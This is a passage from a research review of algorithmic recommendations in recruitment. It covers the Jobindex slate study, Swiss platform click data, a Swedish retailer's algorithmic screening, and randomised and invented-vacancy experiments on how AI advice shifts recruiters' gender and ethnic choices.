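At Jobindex the total was also higher in checked jobs, and this kind of reshuffling cannot raise a total. Reshuffling alone also explains less than 0.01 of the 0.063 lead. If the total had stayed at 0.813 and a quarter of the contacts had come from the slate, with its ratio of 0.791, the ratio for the later searches would have been about 0.82.

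Combined with the difference between the jobs, however, it could explain all of the lead. If the checked jobs would have had a ratio of 0.84 to 0.86 without any slate (the 0.813 from skipped jobs plus the gap of 0.030 to 0.046 in the slates), then excluding contacts from the slate would leave a ratio of roughly 0.86 to 0.88 for the later searches. The actual ratio was 0.876. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the slate gave recruiters "inspiration", and it may have, but the figures can be explained without it.

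### Correcting a skew without seeing gender

Recruiters could have deliberately corrected the slate only if they had some other way to tell which candidates were women, since the search results hide this.

The interviews give little sign that recruiters were trying to make the selection fairer. Kaya and Bogers asked the ten recruiters to imagine a search for an IT manager whose top results were all men. One recruiter objected that the list was stereotypical. Three others tried to justify it, two of whom believed that the ranking depended only on the search criteria.

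On the slate, the ratio rose most between the people recruiters viewed (0.650) and those whose CVs they opened (0.743). At that point recruiters had seen only a summary without a name or photo, so it is hard to see how they could have corrected the ratio deliberately. In jobs where recruiters ignored the slate, nearly all of the rise came later, between opening a CV and contacting the person. A full CV contains more clues to gender, so deliberate correction is more plausible in these jobs.

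Such clues can be indirect. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani said that people associate having captained a college softball team with a particular group. He also described a hiring system in which applicants play a fixed set of games. Applicants never give their name, gender, race or age, but he and his colleagues still found biases between groups in the results. A selection can therefore change a group's share even when the data doesn't record who belongs to it.

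The same can happen when a recruiter corrects a skew. Suppose a recommender scores candidates out of 100 and puts everyone with at least 70 on the slate, but gives women 5 points too few. A man then needs a true score of 70 to appear, while a woman needs 75. If women and men are otherwise equally qualified, the women on the slate will be better matches on average than the men. A recruiter who contacts the best matches will therefore choose women from the slate at a higher rate than men, even without knowing anyone's gender. But the recruiter cannot help women whose true scores are between 70 and 74, because they are not on the slate and could be found only through a separate search.

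It is unclear whether this happened at Jobindex. A uniform penalty like this would usually push women down the list and make the top less balanced than the rest, but Jobindex's top-K was more balanced. The recommender might still underrate women in some occupations and not in others. If recruiters do correct its errors this way, the benefit depends on them judging matches better than the recommender does. Their corrections would not protect women from a skew that recruiters share, such as a preference for unbroken careers, and recruiters could not tell whether they had made the outcome fairer.

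### A trial that could settle the question

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. When a recruiter opened a job, the software would randomly show or hide the slate. It would also save the hidden slates so researchers could check that both groups of jobs started with equally balanced slates. Randomising separately within each job category and level of service would keep the job mix and the time available similar in both groups.

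Researchers would then compare all the jobs in which the software showed the slate with all those in which it hid the slate. They would have to include jobs in which recruiters ignored the slate, because leaving those out would let recruiters' choices affect the comparison again. Including them makes the effect harder to detect. If recruiters checked 63% of the slates they were shown, as they did during the study, and checking itself raised the ratio by 0.041, showing the slate would raise the ratio by only about 0.026 and women's share of contacts by about 0.8 percentage points.

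Jobindex handles enough jobs for a trial to detect an effect of this size. Suppose that women's share of contacts varies from job to job with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an assumption, not a published figure). The trial would then need about 17,000 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. Jobindex's recruiters completed an average of almost 2,200 of the study's jobs a month, so the trial would take about 15 months. Randomising within job categories could shorten it by removing some of the variation.

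Recruiters might also learn useful search terms from one slate and use them in a later job where the slate was hidden. That would make the two groups look more alike and hide part of the benefit. Assigning some recruiters to work without slates for the whole trial would limit this but would leave far fewer independent units to compare.

Researchers could test the "inspiration" explanation by adding a third group of jobs, in which recruiters see the slate only after finishing their own search. If the slate helps by giving recruiters ideas, their searches should be less balanced in this group than when they see the slate first. If it helps only by supplying good candidates, the order should make little difference to the total.

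Trials of this kind are practical. *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations* (Horton, 2017) reports a field experiment in which some employers received recommended candidates, and compares those employers with a control group. The recommendations helped most with jobs likely to attract few applicants, which is another reason to account for the type of job in a trial at Jobindex.

Following candidates until someone is hired would be harder. Jobindex would have to ask employers whom they chose or match its records to employment registers. Each job also typically leads to only one hire, so the outcome varies much more by chance than the make-up of some 23 contacts. Even if the whole rise of 0.8 percentage points carried through to hires, detecting it would take about four times as many jobs, or roughly five years at Jobindex's pace. Unless several job portals ran the trial together,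 a shorter one could detect only a larger effect.

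## Records and interviews from other recruiting workplaces

The Jobindex record does not show how recruiters treat people with similar CVs, and it covers only one portal and one recommender. Other researchers have tracked recruiters' clicks on a Swiss job platform, examined a Swedish retailer's switch to algorithmic screening, and compared an American company's interview choices with those of two algorithms. Interviews with recruiters help explain why they follow some recommendations and not others.

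### Similar candidates on a Swiss job platform

Job-Room, the Swiss public employment service's recruitment platform, holds more than 150,000 profiles at any time. A recruiter enters the criteria for a job, receives a list of matching candidates, opens some of their profiles and clicks a button to get a candidate's contact details. Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler analysed ten months of this activity in 2017 (*How clicks on a job platform can reveal gender, ethnic, and racial bias*, 2021). The data covered 452,729 searches by 43,352 recruiters, who opened about 3.4 million profiles, according to LSE's *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021).

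The data record who appeared in each search, which profiles the recruiter opened and for how long, and whether the recruiter clicked for contact details. The researchers also had profile information, such as work experience, language skills, nationality and gender, so they could compare people in the same search who had similar profiles but differed in origin or gender. Because these people had come up for the same job, the job mix could not create a gap between them, as it can at Jobindex. The comparison relies on statistical adjustment, so a difference in the profiles that the data did not capture could still affect it.

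On average, recruiters were 6.5% less likely to contact immigrants than Swiss job seekers with otherwise identical characteristics. The gap ranged from 4% to 19% depending on the country of origin, according to a Nature Asia press summary, and was 17% for people from Sub-Saharan Africa, TechTarget reported. If recruiters contacted 100 out of 1,000 Swiss candidates, they would contact about 93 out of 1,000 similar immigrants at the average gap and 81 at the largest. Extensive work experience did not make up for the disadvantage.

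The researchers also linked the profiles to the unemployment register to measure whether contacts lead to jobs, which the Jobindex study does not measure. LSE reported that each click on the contact button raised a person's probability of finding a job in the next three months by 2%. Contacts therefore affect employment, but a gap of a few percent in contacts would by itself produce a much smaller gap in employment.

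The Swiss National Science Foundation's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites* reports that the researchers found no gender penalty on average. However, women were 7% less likely than men to be contacted in the five occupations with the fewest women, and 13% more likely in the five with the most. The largest penalty that Hangartner and colleagues mention was 50%, for women in skilled forestry, fishery and hunting work.

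At Jobindex, the gap among electricians was much larger (a ratio of 0.59), and even among nurses the ratio favoured men. One likely reason is that the Danish ratios, unlike the Swiss ones, do not adjust for qualifications. If Danish recruiters behave like Swiss ones, much of the gap among electricians would come from differences between women's and men's CVs, and relatively little from unequal treatment of similar CVs. But Swiss recruiters could see a candidate's gender, while Jobindex hides it in its search results, so the two groups may well behave differently.

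The Swiss penalty for immigrants probably did not arise because recruiters used origin as a quick way to dismiss people. If it had, they would have closed immigrants' profiles sooner, but viewing times differed very little.

Haste still seems to have increased discrimination. Between 11 a.m. and noon, and between 5 and 6 p.m., recruiters spent less time on everyone's profile, and immigrants and ethnic minorities faced up to 20% more discrimination. This increase is relative, so a 20% rise would take a penalty of 6.5% to about 7.8%. Hangartner and colleagues point out that the same recruiter decided differently at different times of day, and they suspect that unconscious stereotypes have more influence when people are tired or want to go home.

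The result supports Kaya and Bogers's idea that deliberation leads to fairer choices, and it rests on a direct measure of time. It is still a correlation, and recruiters may leave certain kinds of jobs until the end of the day. The effect is also modest, since most of the penalty was present even when recruiters took their time.

The Swiss data show how recruiters treated people who were already on a list, but not who was missing from it or whether recruiters would have chosen differently without a list. The sample also includes relatively few management jobs.

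### A proportionate list that recruiters made less diverse

In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) studied one of Sweden's largest food retailers as it moved from traditional to algorithmic recruitment. They compared the outcomes of the two processes using employment records and job applications. The company wanted a more diverse workforce, but the algorithmic process produced a less diverse one.

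In an interview for Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, Bursell explained how this happened. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about the job's mandatory requirements and took a personality test, sometimes with a problem-solving test as well. An algorithm calculated how well they met the requirements and listed the qualified ones. Recruiting managers then chose whom to interview.

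People with non-European-sounding names did as well on the tests as everyone else and were proportionately represented on the list, but managers then rejected a disproportionate number of them. The parity ratio for ethnic minorities was therefore close to 1 after the algorithm had finished and fell below 1 during the human review. Managers did invite women in proportion to their numbers on the list.

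Bursell and Roumbanis attribute the decline in diversity mainly to an unintended interaction between people and the algorithm. Bias among the managers cannot fully explain it, because selection was more diverse when recruiters ran the entire process themselves. The researchers use the term "meta-algorithmic judgment" in analysing how managers respond to automated hiring.

The data do not show why managers chose differently when they had a list, and the following two explanations are speculative. Bursell thinks recruiters may create diversity in their own way in the traditional process, even if they do not always pick the applicants with the most merit. For example, they might value a language that many customers speak, which the tests would not measure. Managers with a list might also assume that the tests have already identified who is qualified, and so feel freer to choose on personal fit.

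The comparison between the two processes has a weakness similar to the one at Jobindex. The shops and jobs that switched first may have differed from the rest, and online tests may have discouraged some people from applying. The drop between the list and the interviews is stronger evidence that human review can make a proportionate list less fair, because everyone compared there went through the same process.

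Unlike Jobindex's recruiters, who could search beyond the slate, the Swedish managers could change the list's make-up only through the people they turned down.

### Recruiters and two algorithms choosing from the same applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared recruiters' choices with those that two algorithms would have made, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The recruiters decided whom to interview without meeting any applicants, and rejected 95% of them. Li and colleagues trained the algorithms on data from 2016 and 2017. Each algorithm then chose from nearly 40,000 later applications, picking as many people each month as the recruiters had.

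One algorithm used supervised learning, which means it learned from past examples with known outcomes. It used data on earlier interviewees to predict each applicant's chance of being hired from their characteristics, and selected the applicants with the highest chance. Li and colleagues believe that most commercial hiring algorithms work in broadly this way. Some vendors go further and train their models to predict which applicants a recruiter would pick, which directly copies recruiters' past choices.

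Supervised learning tends to select people from groups with a proven record at the company. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of this company's applicants but under 5% of its hires. If the model underrates a group with few past hires, it selects few people from that group, so the company gets little evidence that could correct the mistake.

The other algorithm was designed to explore. It made the same kind of prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty:

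score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose education, work history or demographic characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant resembles hundreds of past interviewees and has a predicted chance of 20%, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. Another has an unusual background, a predicted chance of 16% and an uncertainty of 5 points. The supervised algorithm ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring algorithm scores them 23.9 and 25.8 and so ranks the second higher. Once the company has interviewed several people like the second applicant, the uncertainty and the bonus shrink, and the algorithm keeps selecting such people only if enough of them do well.

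The three selections differed sharply. The parity ratios in the table, calculated from the published shares, compare Black and Hispanic applicants with everyone else.

| Who chose | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Women | Parity ratio, Black and Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (all applicants) | 58% | 29% | 13% | 33% | 1 |
| Recruiters | 57% | 34% | 9.4% | 34% | about 0.7 |
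| Supervised algorithm | about 56% | 40% | 4.2% | 41% | about 0.3 |
| Exploring algorithm | 43% | 33% | 24.3% | 38% | about 2.1 |

The recruiters' choices were closer to ethnic parity than the supervised algorithm's, much as Jobindex's recruiters came closer to gender parity than their recommender. The recruiters here were near gender parity, and both algorithms selected more women than the recruiters did. Kaya and Bogers's warning that full automation could widen gender gaps therefore does not apply to every algorithm.

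Both algorithms also seemed better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The company hired 10% of the people its recruiters chose to interview. Li and colleagues estimate that it would have hired 32% of the supervised algorithm's choices and 27% of the exploring algorithm's. Many of the people the algorithms chose never had an interview, so Li and colleagues inferred their chances from similar applicants who did.

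That inference would fail if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data did not record. This could be tested because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot such weaknesses, the applicants who got past strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones, but they did not.

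The random assignment also suggests what would happen if recruiters followed an algorithm only when undecided. Some applicants got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, the company was more likely to hire those who scored high on either algorithm. High scorers on the exploring algorithm were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers on the supervised one were less likely to be. Using an algorithm as a tie-breaker could therefore raise or lower diversity, depending on its design.

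Li and colleagues also tested the exploring algorithm with race, ethnicity and gender hidden. The share of Black and Hispanic people in its selection fell from 24% to 14%, still higher than in the recruiters' selection, and the share of Asian people rose from 43% to 63%. Without ethnicity data, the algorithm treated many Asian applicants as unusual because of their education and work history.

The study's main limitation for questions about oversight is that no recruiter saw the algorithms' choices. It compares people and algorithms working separately, but the Swedish case shows that combining them can produce worse results than people working alone. The study also measures candidates' quality by whether the company hired them, so any bias in the company's interviews carries over into that measure.

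### Why recruiters depart from recommendations

Fernandez Cruz (2024), in *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, interviewed 42 US recruiters who used algorithmic tools to find candidates. Most used LinkedIn Recruiter, which can search and filter profiles and recommend matches.

Hiring managers' wishes strongly influenced the recruiters. Eighteen said management had directly asked them to meet diversity quotas for race and gender. To do so, some searched profiles for the names of groups such as the Black Business Student Association. A finance recruiter filling jobs in Asia, however, was told to find people who would "feel comfortable there", and understood this as a request for Asian candidates only. A legal recruiter said she would not send her best candidate to a conservative law firm if the person's profile had a Black Lives Matter banner.

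Recruiters who depart from a list can therefore either raise or lower a group's share, depending partly on what the employer wants. The employer's influence also means that a recruiter is not an entirely independent check on the process. One technical recruiter explained that if a client dislikes a candidate she has sent, "that reflects back on me". A recruiter in her position has good reason to reject a recommended candidate who fits the advertisement but not the client's tastes, whatever the effect on fairness.

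Recruiters also saw this kind of judgement as their expertise. Fernandez Cruz calls it process expertise, or knowledge of how a particular organisation works and what its managers will accept. Some recruiters used profile photos to judge whether a person had enough "polish" or "maturity", and graduation years to estimate age. Software that matches skills would miss these cues, but using them can easily introduce bias about age, class or ethnicity.

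Six of the 42 recruiters kept strictly to the advertised requirements. Some of them knew little about the company they were recruiting for and had strict guidelines from their hiring managers. This suggests that recruiters depart less from the software's recommendations when they know less about the client, though six people are too few to establish a pattern.

Time pressure can make recruiters rely more on the software or more on their own judgement. One recruiter at a technology company saved time by filtering for the qualifications managers liked to see, which leaves more of the selection to the software. But Fernandez Cruz also argues that pressure to work fast leads recruiters to fall back on personal judgements and stereotypes. This fits the Swiss results for late morning and early evening. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median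 of 31 seconds on each CV.

Distrust of the software is another reason recruiters depart from its recommendations. *Boolean Clashes* (2025), Mona Sloane's opinion article in Communications of the ACM, draws on her research with recruiters to explain this distrust. Many of them learned their trade with Boolean search, which combines keywords using AND, OR and NOT and lets them see how adding a term changes the results. AI search interprets the terms instead. A recruiter who needs someone living in New York City for tax reasons may get people from Hoboken, New Jersey, at the top of the list, then people from the Hudson Valley when repeating the search a few hours later.

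Since recruiters cannot tell why this happens, they cannot correct it by changing a keyword. They also know that the system learns from their clicks. Some try to confuse it by running many different searches, then save all the results in a spreadsheet and go through them by hand. Others guess candidates' gender or ethnicity from where they live or studied, to make sure the pool is diverse. Sloane argues that such workarounds use up much of the time the software was supposed to save and leave room for recruiters' own biases.

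Her account may explain why some Jobindex recruiters distrusted the recommender at first. Skipping the recommended list let them keep using a keyword search whose results they could understand.

The people who buy these systems may be less sceptical of them than the people who use them. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of social inequality in the design and use of AI* (Sartori and Collett, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people, mostly in leadership positions, at seven Italian companies that develop recruitment AI and five that use it. The interviewees tended to regard AI as a neutral assessor without human biases, often did not understand how the systems worked, and cared more about productivity than about inequality. Managers who think this way have little reason to give recruiters extra time to check a list for skew.

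Interviews like these can reveal motives that click data cannot, but they are weak evidence of how often recruiters do something or how it affects the outcome. Fernandez Cruz notes that his method cannot fully separate what recruiters say from what they do. Recruiters may also be reluctant to admit that they follow the software blindly, so interviews probably overstate how often they override it.

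### Platforms that show a score by default

How a platform presents its recommendations can affect whether recruiters form their own view first. *Humanless Resources?* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The group found that the platforms presented algorithmic assessments as the default and offered little or no explanation of how they scored CVs.

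The investigators also checked whether the scores were consistent. They created ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten test candidates with the same CV, and had each candidate apply for one job. They then had all ten apply for the same job, and repeated the tests for a legal officer. Identical CVs received different scores on both platforms. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than ones written by people, even though the ChatGPT CVs left out the names of employers and universities.

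A score that changes when nothing about the candidate has changed is poor advice, so a recruiter who ignores it is not necessarily showing algorithm aversion. Recruiters would rarely notice the problem, because a real candidate usually applies once and gets one score.

Random variation alone would not favour women or men. It would make selection more arbitrary and bring the mix of people selected closer to the mix of applicants. A preference for AI-written CVs could favour some groups if they use AI tools more than others, but Privacy International tested consistency and did not compare groups.

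The tests covered only two platforms and did not involve working recruiters, so they cannot show how much a default score influences a decision. They do show that skipping the recommendations can take more effort on some platforms than on others. A Jobindex recruiter can ignore the slate and start with a keyword search, while a recruiter whose software displays a score by default has to set aside a number already on the screen.

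## Field experiments in real hiring

Recruiters at Jobindex chose which slates to check, so differences between the jobs may explain the gap that Kaya and Bogers found. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which evaluators see an algorithm's advice. If those evaluators favour different candidates from the evaluators who don't see it, the difference is due to either the advice or luck, and luck is an unlikely explanation in a large enough trial.

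Trials in real hiring differ in what they randomise. Some randomise the advice, so that evaluators judge similar candidates with or without a score or recommendation. This is close to the choice between checking the list and skipping it, because only the advice changes. Other trials randomise the tool that gathers information, such as an interview conducted by a person or by software. These trials provide little evidence about the effect of reading a list, because a new kind of interview changes what recruiters know about every candidate and often which candidates stay in the running. A trial can also randomise the reviewer, with a person assessing some applications and an algorithm assessing others. This can show whether the person or the algorithm favours women more, but not what happens when the person sees the algorithm's choice.

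### Who completes an application when AI will assess it

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran two linked experiments while recruiting a web developer in the United States. They advertised the job for a month, and 726 people expressed interest, about three-quarters of them men. The researchers invited all 726 to an online interview with five questions and typed answers. In the invitation, they randomly told applicants either that AI software would assess their answers or that a hiring team would. The interview was otherwise the same.

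| Expected reviewer | Women who completed the interview | Men who completed it | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring team | 52% | 60% | 0.85 |
| AI software | about 69% | about 48% | about 1.5 |

Expecting AI made women more likely to finish and men less likely. The gap went from 9 percentage points in men's favour to about 22 in women's, a change of roughly 30 points, or 27 after adjusting for things like training and experience. The paper's summary describes the 27 to 30 points as women's lead over men, but its figures show that this is the change in the gap. Women made up 22% of those who finished when expecting a hiring team and 29% of those who finished when expecting AI, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

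The likely reason is that women expected fairer treatment from software. In a separate survey of 129 people in the American tech workforce, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI. Women who had finished the interview were about equally likely to report concerns about bias whether people or AI assessed them. This would be expected if the women most worried about human bias had already dropped out.

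This effect depends on people knowing how an employer will assess them. It could matter a great deal in screening, but much less in sourcing, where people do not know that software has ranked them.

### How an AI score changes evaluators' ratings

In their second experiment, Avery and colleagues randomised the advice. They recruited 507 workers in the American technology industry, 84% of whom had experience of hiring decisions, to rate applicants from the first experiment. Each evaluator read the interview answers and short profiles of two women and two men, and rated from 0 to 100 how well each would do the job. The ratings helped determine who would get an offer.

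Some evaluators saw the applicants' first names, some saw the names and the AI's score out of 100, and some saw neither. The AI had scored women and men about equally, with averages of 32 and 30.

| What evaluators saw | Evaluators | Average gender gap in ratings | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 202 | 2.9 points, favouring men | 3% |
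| Names and AI score | 145 | 1.1 points, favouring men | 61% |
| Neither | 156 | 0.2 points | 92% |

Avery and colleagues conclude that showing evaluators the AI score closes the gender gap, but the average difference in the gap between evaluators with and without the score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Their table shows a significant gap in one group and an insignificant gap in the other, which does not prove that the groups differ. At the 90th percentile of ratings, women gained 6.6 points relative to men when evaluators saw the score (p = 0.02). This could matter more than the average because employers pick from the top, but it was the only one of four such comparisons that showed a clear change.

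The evidence that names caused the gap is stronger. After adjusting for applicants' characteristics, revealing names shifted the ratings 3.9 points in men's favour, a statistically significant change. If an AI score helps mainly by offsetting what evaluators infer from a woman's name, it has less to offset at Jobindex, where search results hide names.

The score seems to have mattered most to the roughly 40% of evaluators who thought men were better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points below men without the score, but only 0.6 points below with it. The other evaluators' ratings showed no significant gender gap in either case. Avery and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that advice can correct the ratings of people who hold a stereotype.

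Evaluators moved their ratings toward the AI's scores but rarely matched them. Their average rating fell from 73 to 56 when they saw the AI's much lower scores, yet only 8% of their ratings were within five points of the AI's. They were also more likely to go below the AI's score for a woman than for a man, so some of their original preference for men remained.

Avery and colleagues then combined the two experiments to estimate the effect of using AI at both stages. Among applicants at the 90th percentile of ratings, women's share rose by 7.7 percentage points, or 160%, which implies an increase from about 5% to 12 or 13%. Most of that rise came from the evaluators, while the rise at the median came entirely from the change in who applied.

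They also estimated the outcome of selecting applicants by the AI's scores alone. From the 75th to the 90th percentile, women's share was about the same as when applicants were rated by people who could see the scores. Human review of this fairly even-handed AI therefore made little difference to women's chances near the top. Lower down, women's share was somewhat higher under the human ratings than under the AI's scores alone.

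### Recommending workers to employers

Avery and colleagues' evaluators had to rate whoever they were given. The employers in Horton's earlier trial had more freedom, as did Jobindex's recruiters. Horton's trial took place on oDesk, then the largest online labour market. It also randomised which employers received advice from an algorithm, which suggested suitable workers by name.

Employers acted on the recommendations. Those who received recommendations for technical vacancies filled 20% more of these vacancies than the control group did. Horton found no evidence that these employers hired fewer people who weren't recommended. The workers they recruited because of the advice were statistically indistinguishable from those employers recruit on their own, so the algorithm seems to have saved employers effort without changing their preferences.

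Horton's summary of the results does not break them down by gender, but because the recommendations did not crowd out other hires, a skewed list could lower the parity ratio while still improving women's prospects. Suppose that equal numbers of women and men are looking for work, and that employers without recommendations hire 20 of each. If recommendations lead employers to hire two more women and six more men, without displacing anyone, the parity ratio falls from 1 to 0.85 even though more women have jobs.

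Jobindex's recruiters have less room for such additions because they aim for a set range of contacts per job. A candidate they take from the slate will often replace one they would have found by searching. Horton's result on crowding out may therefore not apply to contacts, even if a good slate also helps employers fill more jobs.

### Recruiters who see an AI interview report

In a more recent trial, reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot, Ansari and colleagues (2025) tested whether recruiters make better choices when they see an AI's assessment. They advertised four kinds of engineering job, and 1,108 applicants completed an interview with an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to one of two groups of recruiters. Both groups saw their applicants' CVs and a score for how well each CV matched the job, but only one group saw the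 AI's reports on the applicants' skills.

The recruiters' shortlists went to hiring managers who did not know which group had chosen whom. The managers passed 46% of the people shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it, counting people who missed the final interview as failures. Recruiters with the report had picked people with lower CV scores but higher AI skill ratings, so the advice changed their decisions.

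The size of the benefit is uncertain because only 140 people reached the final stage. Each recruiter also worked in only one group, so differences between recruiters may have contributed to the measured benefit. Two of the four researchers have ties to micro1, the company whose platform conducted the AI interviews.

Aka and colleagues do not report how many women each group shortlisted. Better selection by the managers' standard could mean more women, fewer or the same number. A second trial on the same platform provides some evidence on age. The researchers ranked applicants by AI interview score and by CV score. The third of applicants who gained most from the AI ranking were 24 on average, and the third who lost most were 27. The gap is small, but older applicants could be at a disadvantage if recruiters followed such scores across a wider range of ages.

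### Trials that change the interview

That second trial randomised who was invited to use the information-gathering tool, an AI interview. Of 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job, about three-quarters were invited to the interview before a recruiter looked at them, and the rest went straight to a recruiter. A quarter of those invited completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Women were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than comparable men to drop out. A tool like this can therefore change the share of women among candidates before recruiters receive any advice.

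Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a much larger trial of this kind, with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a recruiter or an AI voice agent, though some could choose. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, but this figure combines women and men, so it does not show whether the gender mix of those hired changed.

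The trial's clearest result on gender is about applicants' experience. In the 2025 version of the paper, 6.0% of survey respondents interviewed by a recruiter reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI. Only 14% of applicants who received the survey completed it, and fewer reports of discrimination do not necessarily mean that more women were hired.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomised the interview format for over 3,000 applicants to American tech jobs. Asking applicants to record their answers alone reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points compared with requiring no interview. Women were 5 points less likely than men to complete these recorded interviews. This is compatible with the earlier finding that women were more willing to finish when they expected AI to assess them, because that experiment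 gave everyone the same typed questions and varied only the expected reviewer.

Recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI's scores than in those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from under-represented ethnic minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores also generally predicted the state of applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, as did how well they predicted careers, which fits the Swiss evidence that recruiters discriminate more at certain hours.

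This study, like Li and colleagues' study of two algorithms at a large American company, compares reviewers. It suggests that replacing recruiters with this AI would have produced more diverse shortlists. It does not show whether recruiters who saw the AI's scores would have moved towards them, defended their own choices or ignored the scores.

### When the advice is more or less skewed than the evaluators

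Among these trials, only Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci's second experiment both randomised the advice and reported the results by gender. It also allows a rough calculation of how advice combines with an evaluator's own preferences. Evaluators who saw the AI's scores gave average ratings about 40% of the way from the usual human rating (73) to the AI's average (31). If they gave the AI's score the same weight for women and men, then:

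gap with advice = (0.6 × evaluators' own gap) + (0.4 × gap in the advice)

The evaluators' own gap was 2.9 points in men's favour, and the AI's was about 2 points in women's favour. The formula gives a gap of 0.9 points in men's favour, close to the actual 1.1. Part of the match may be luck, because both gaps are small and imprecise. Still, simple averaging could explain the result even if evaluators never thought about fairness.

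Under this formula, advice helps women whenever it is less skewed against them than the evaluators are, even if it is unfair. An AI that rated women 1 point below men would still have reduced the evaluators' gap from 2.9 to 2.1 points, while one that rated them 10 points below would have doubled it to about 5.7.

Avery and colleagues estimated in more detail how biased the AI could become before it did harm. They found that a 25% bias against women would leave fewer women at the very top of the ratings than hiring without AI, and that smaller biases would not. Their estimate includes the extra women who finished their applications because they expected AI to assess them. A recruiter who checks a list cannot add those applicants, so AI advice alone would probably do harm at a lower level of bias. The estimate also assumes that evaluators would trust a biased score as much as a fair one.

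None of these trials is known to have given evaluators advice more skewed than their own judgement, so the claim that such advice could make hiring less fair rests on calculation so far. Experiments with invented vacancies have tested it more directly.

Jobindex's recommender was more skewed than its recruiters, so simple averaging of the two would predict a lower parity ratio in jobs where recruiters checked the recommendations than in jobs where they skipped them. The ratio was higher. Averaging may fail here partly because Jobindex's recruiters found most of their contacts by searching, which limits how much a skewed list can lower the ratio but does not explain why the ratio would rise.

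## Experiments in which the recommendations are biased

If people average an algorithm's judgement with their own, advice more biased than their own judgement should make their choices less fair. Researchers can test this with invented vacancies, which let them set the size and direction of the bias without anyone losing a real job. The results of two large experiments of this kind seem to conflict. Online participants in an American experiment made choices that closely followed the bias in the advice, while professionals in a European one ignored most of the advice, yet the gender balance of their choices still changed.

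### Choosing three of five candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the United States through an online research platform and had them screen CVs for 16 occupations. Eight were high-status, well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview.

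All five candidates were men. Two were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. Their names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled their race. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and Wilson and colleagues used the ones that a separate group had rated as most similar in quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, because his CV was for a different occupation. The researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which participants chose him, taking this as a sign of inattention. They also discarded trials affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 trials by 528 people.

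Each participant did the task four times, first without advice and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. The researchers had set the recommendations beforehand, so no AI was running during the experiment. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, and severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate bias, the researchers ran CVs through three language models and copied their average bias. For example, the models favoured White men over Black men about 84% of the time in high-status jobs, and also favoured White men in low-status jobs. Other participants saw the moderate bias reversed.

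The table gives the probability that a participant chose a mostly White set (two White candidates and one non-White candidate). The last two columns are calculated from the high-status figures. The parity ratio compares non-White candidates with White ones.

| Advice | Mostly White set, high-status jobs | Mostly White set, low-status jobs | White share of places, high-status jobs | Parity ratio, high-status jobs |
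|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 | 50% | 1.01 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.54 | 50% | 1.02 |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 0.75 | 0.70 | 58% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 0.90 | 0.85 | 63% | 0.58 |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 0.25 | 0.23 | 42% | 1.40 |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0.09 | 0.14 | 36% | 1.74 |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no advice or neutral advice. Biased advice strongly shifted their choices, by about the same amount whichever group it favoured. Human review therefore did little to filter out the bias.

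### What the 90% measures

The 0.90 in the table is the probability that a participant chose both White candidates and only one of the others. Some press reports misread it as meaning that recruiters follow 90% of an AI's recommendations. In the trials behind that figure, the AI recommended two people and participants had to choose three. Someone who ignored the advice, avoided the unqualified candidate and picked three of the other four at random would still have chosen 75% of the people recommended. The participants chose about 95% of them. Also, few participants were experienced recruiters. When asked how much experience they had of hiring or managing employees, they most often answered "a small amount".

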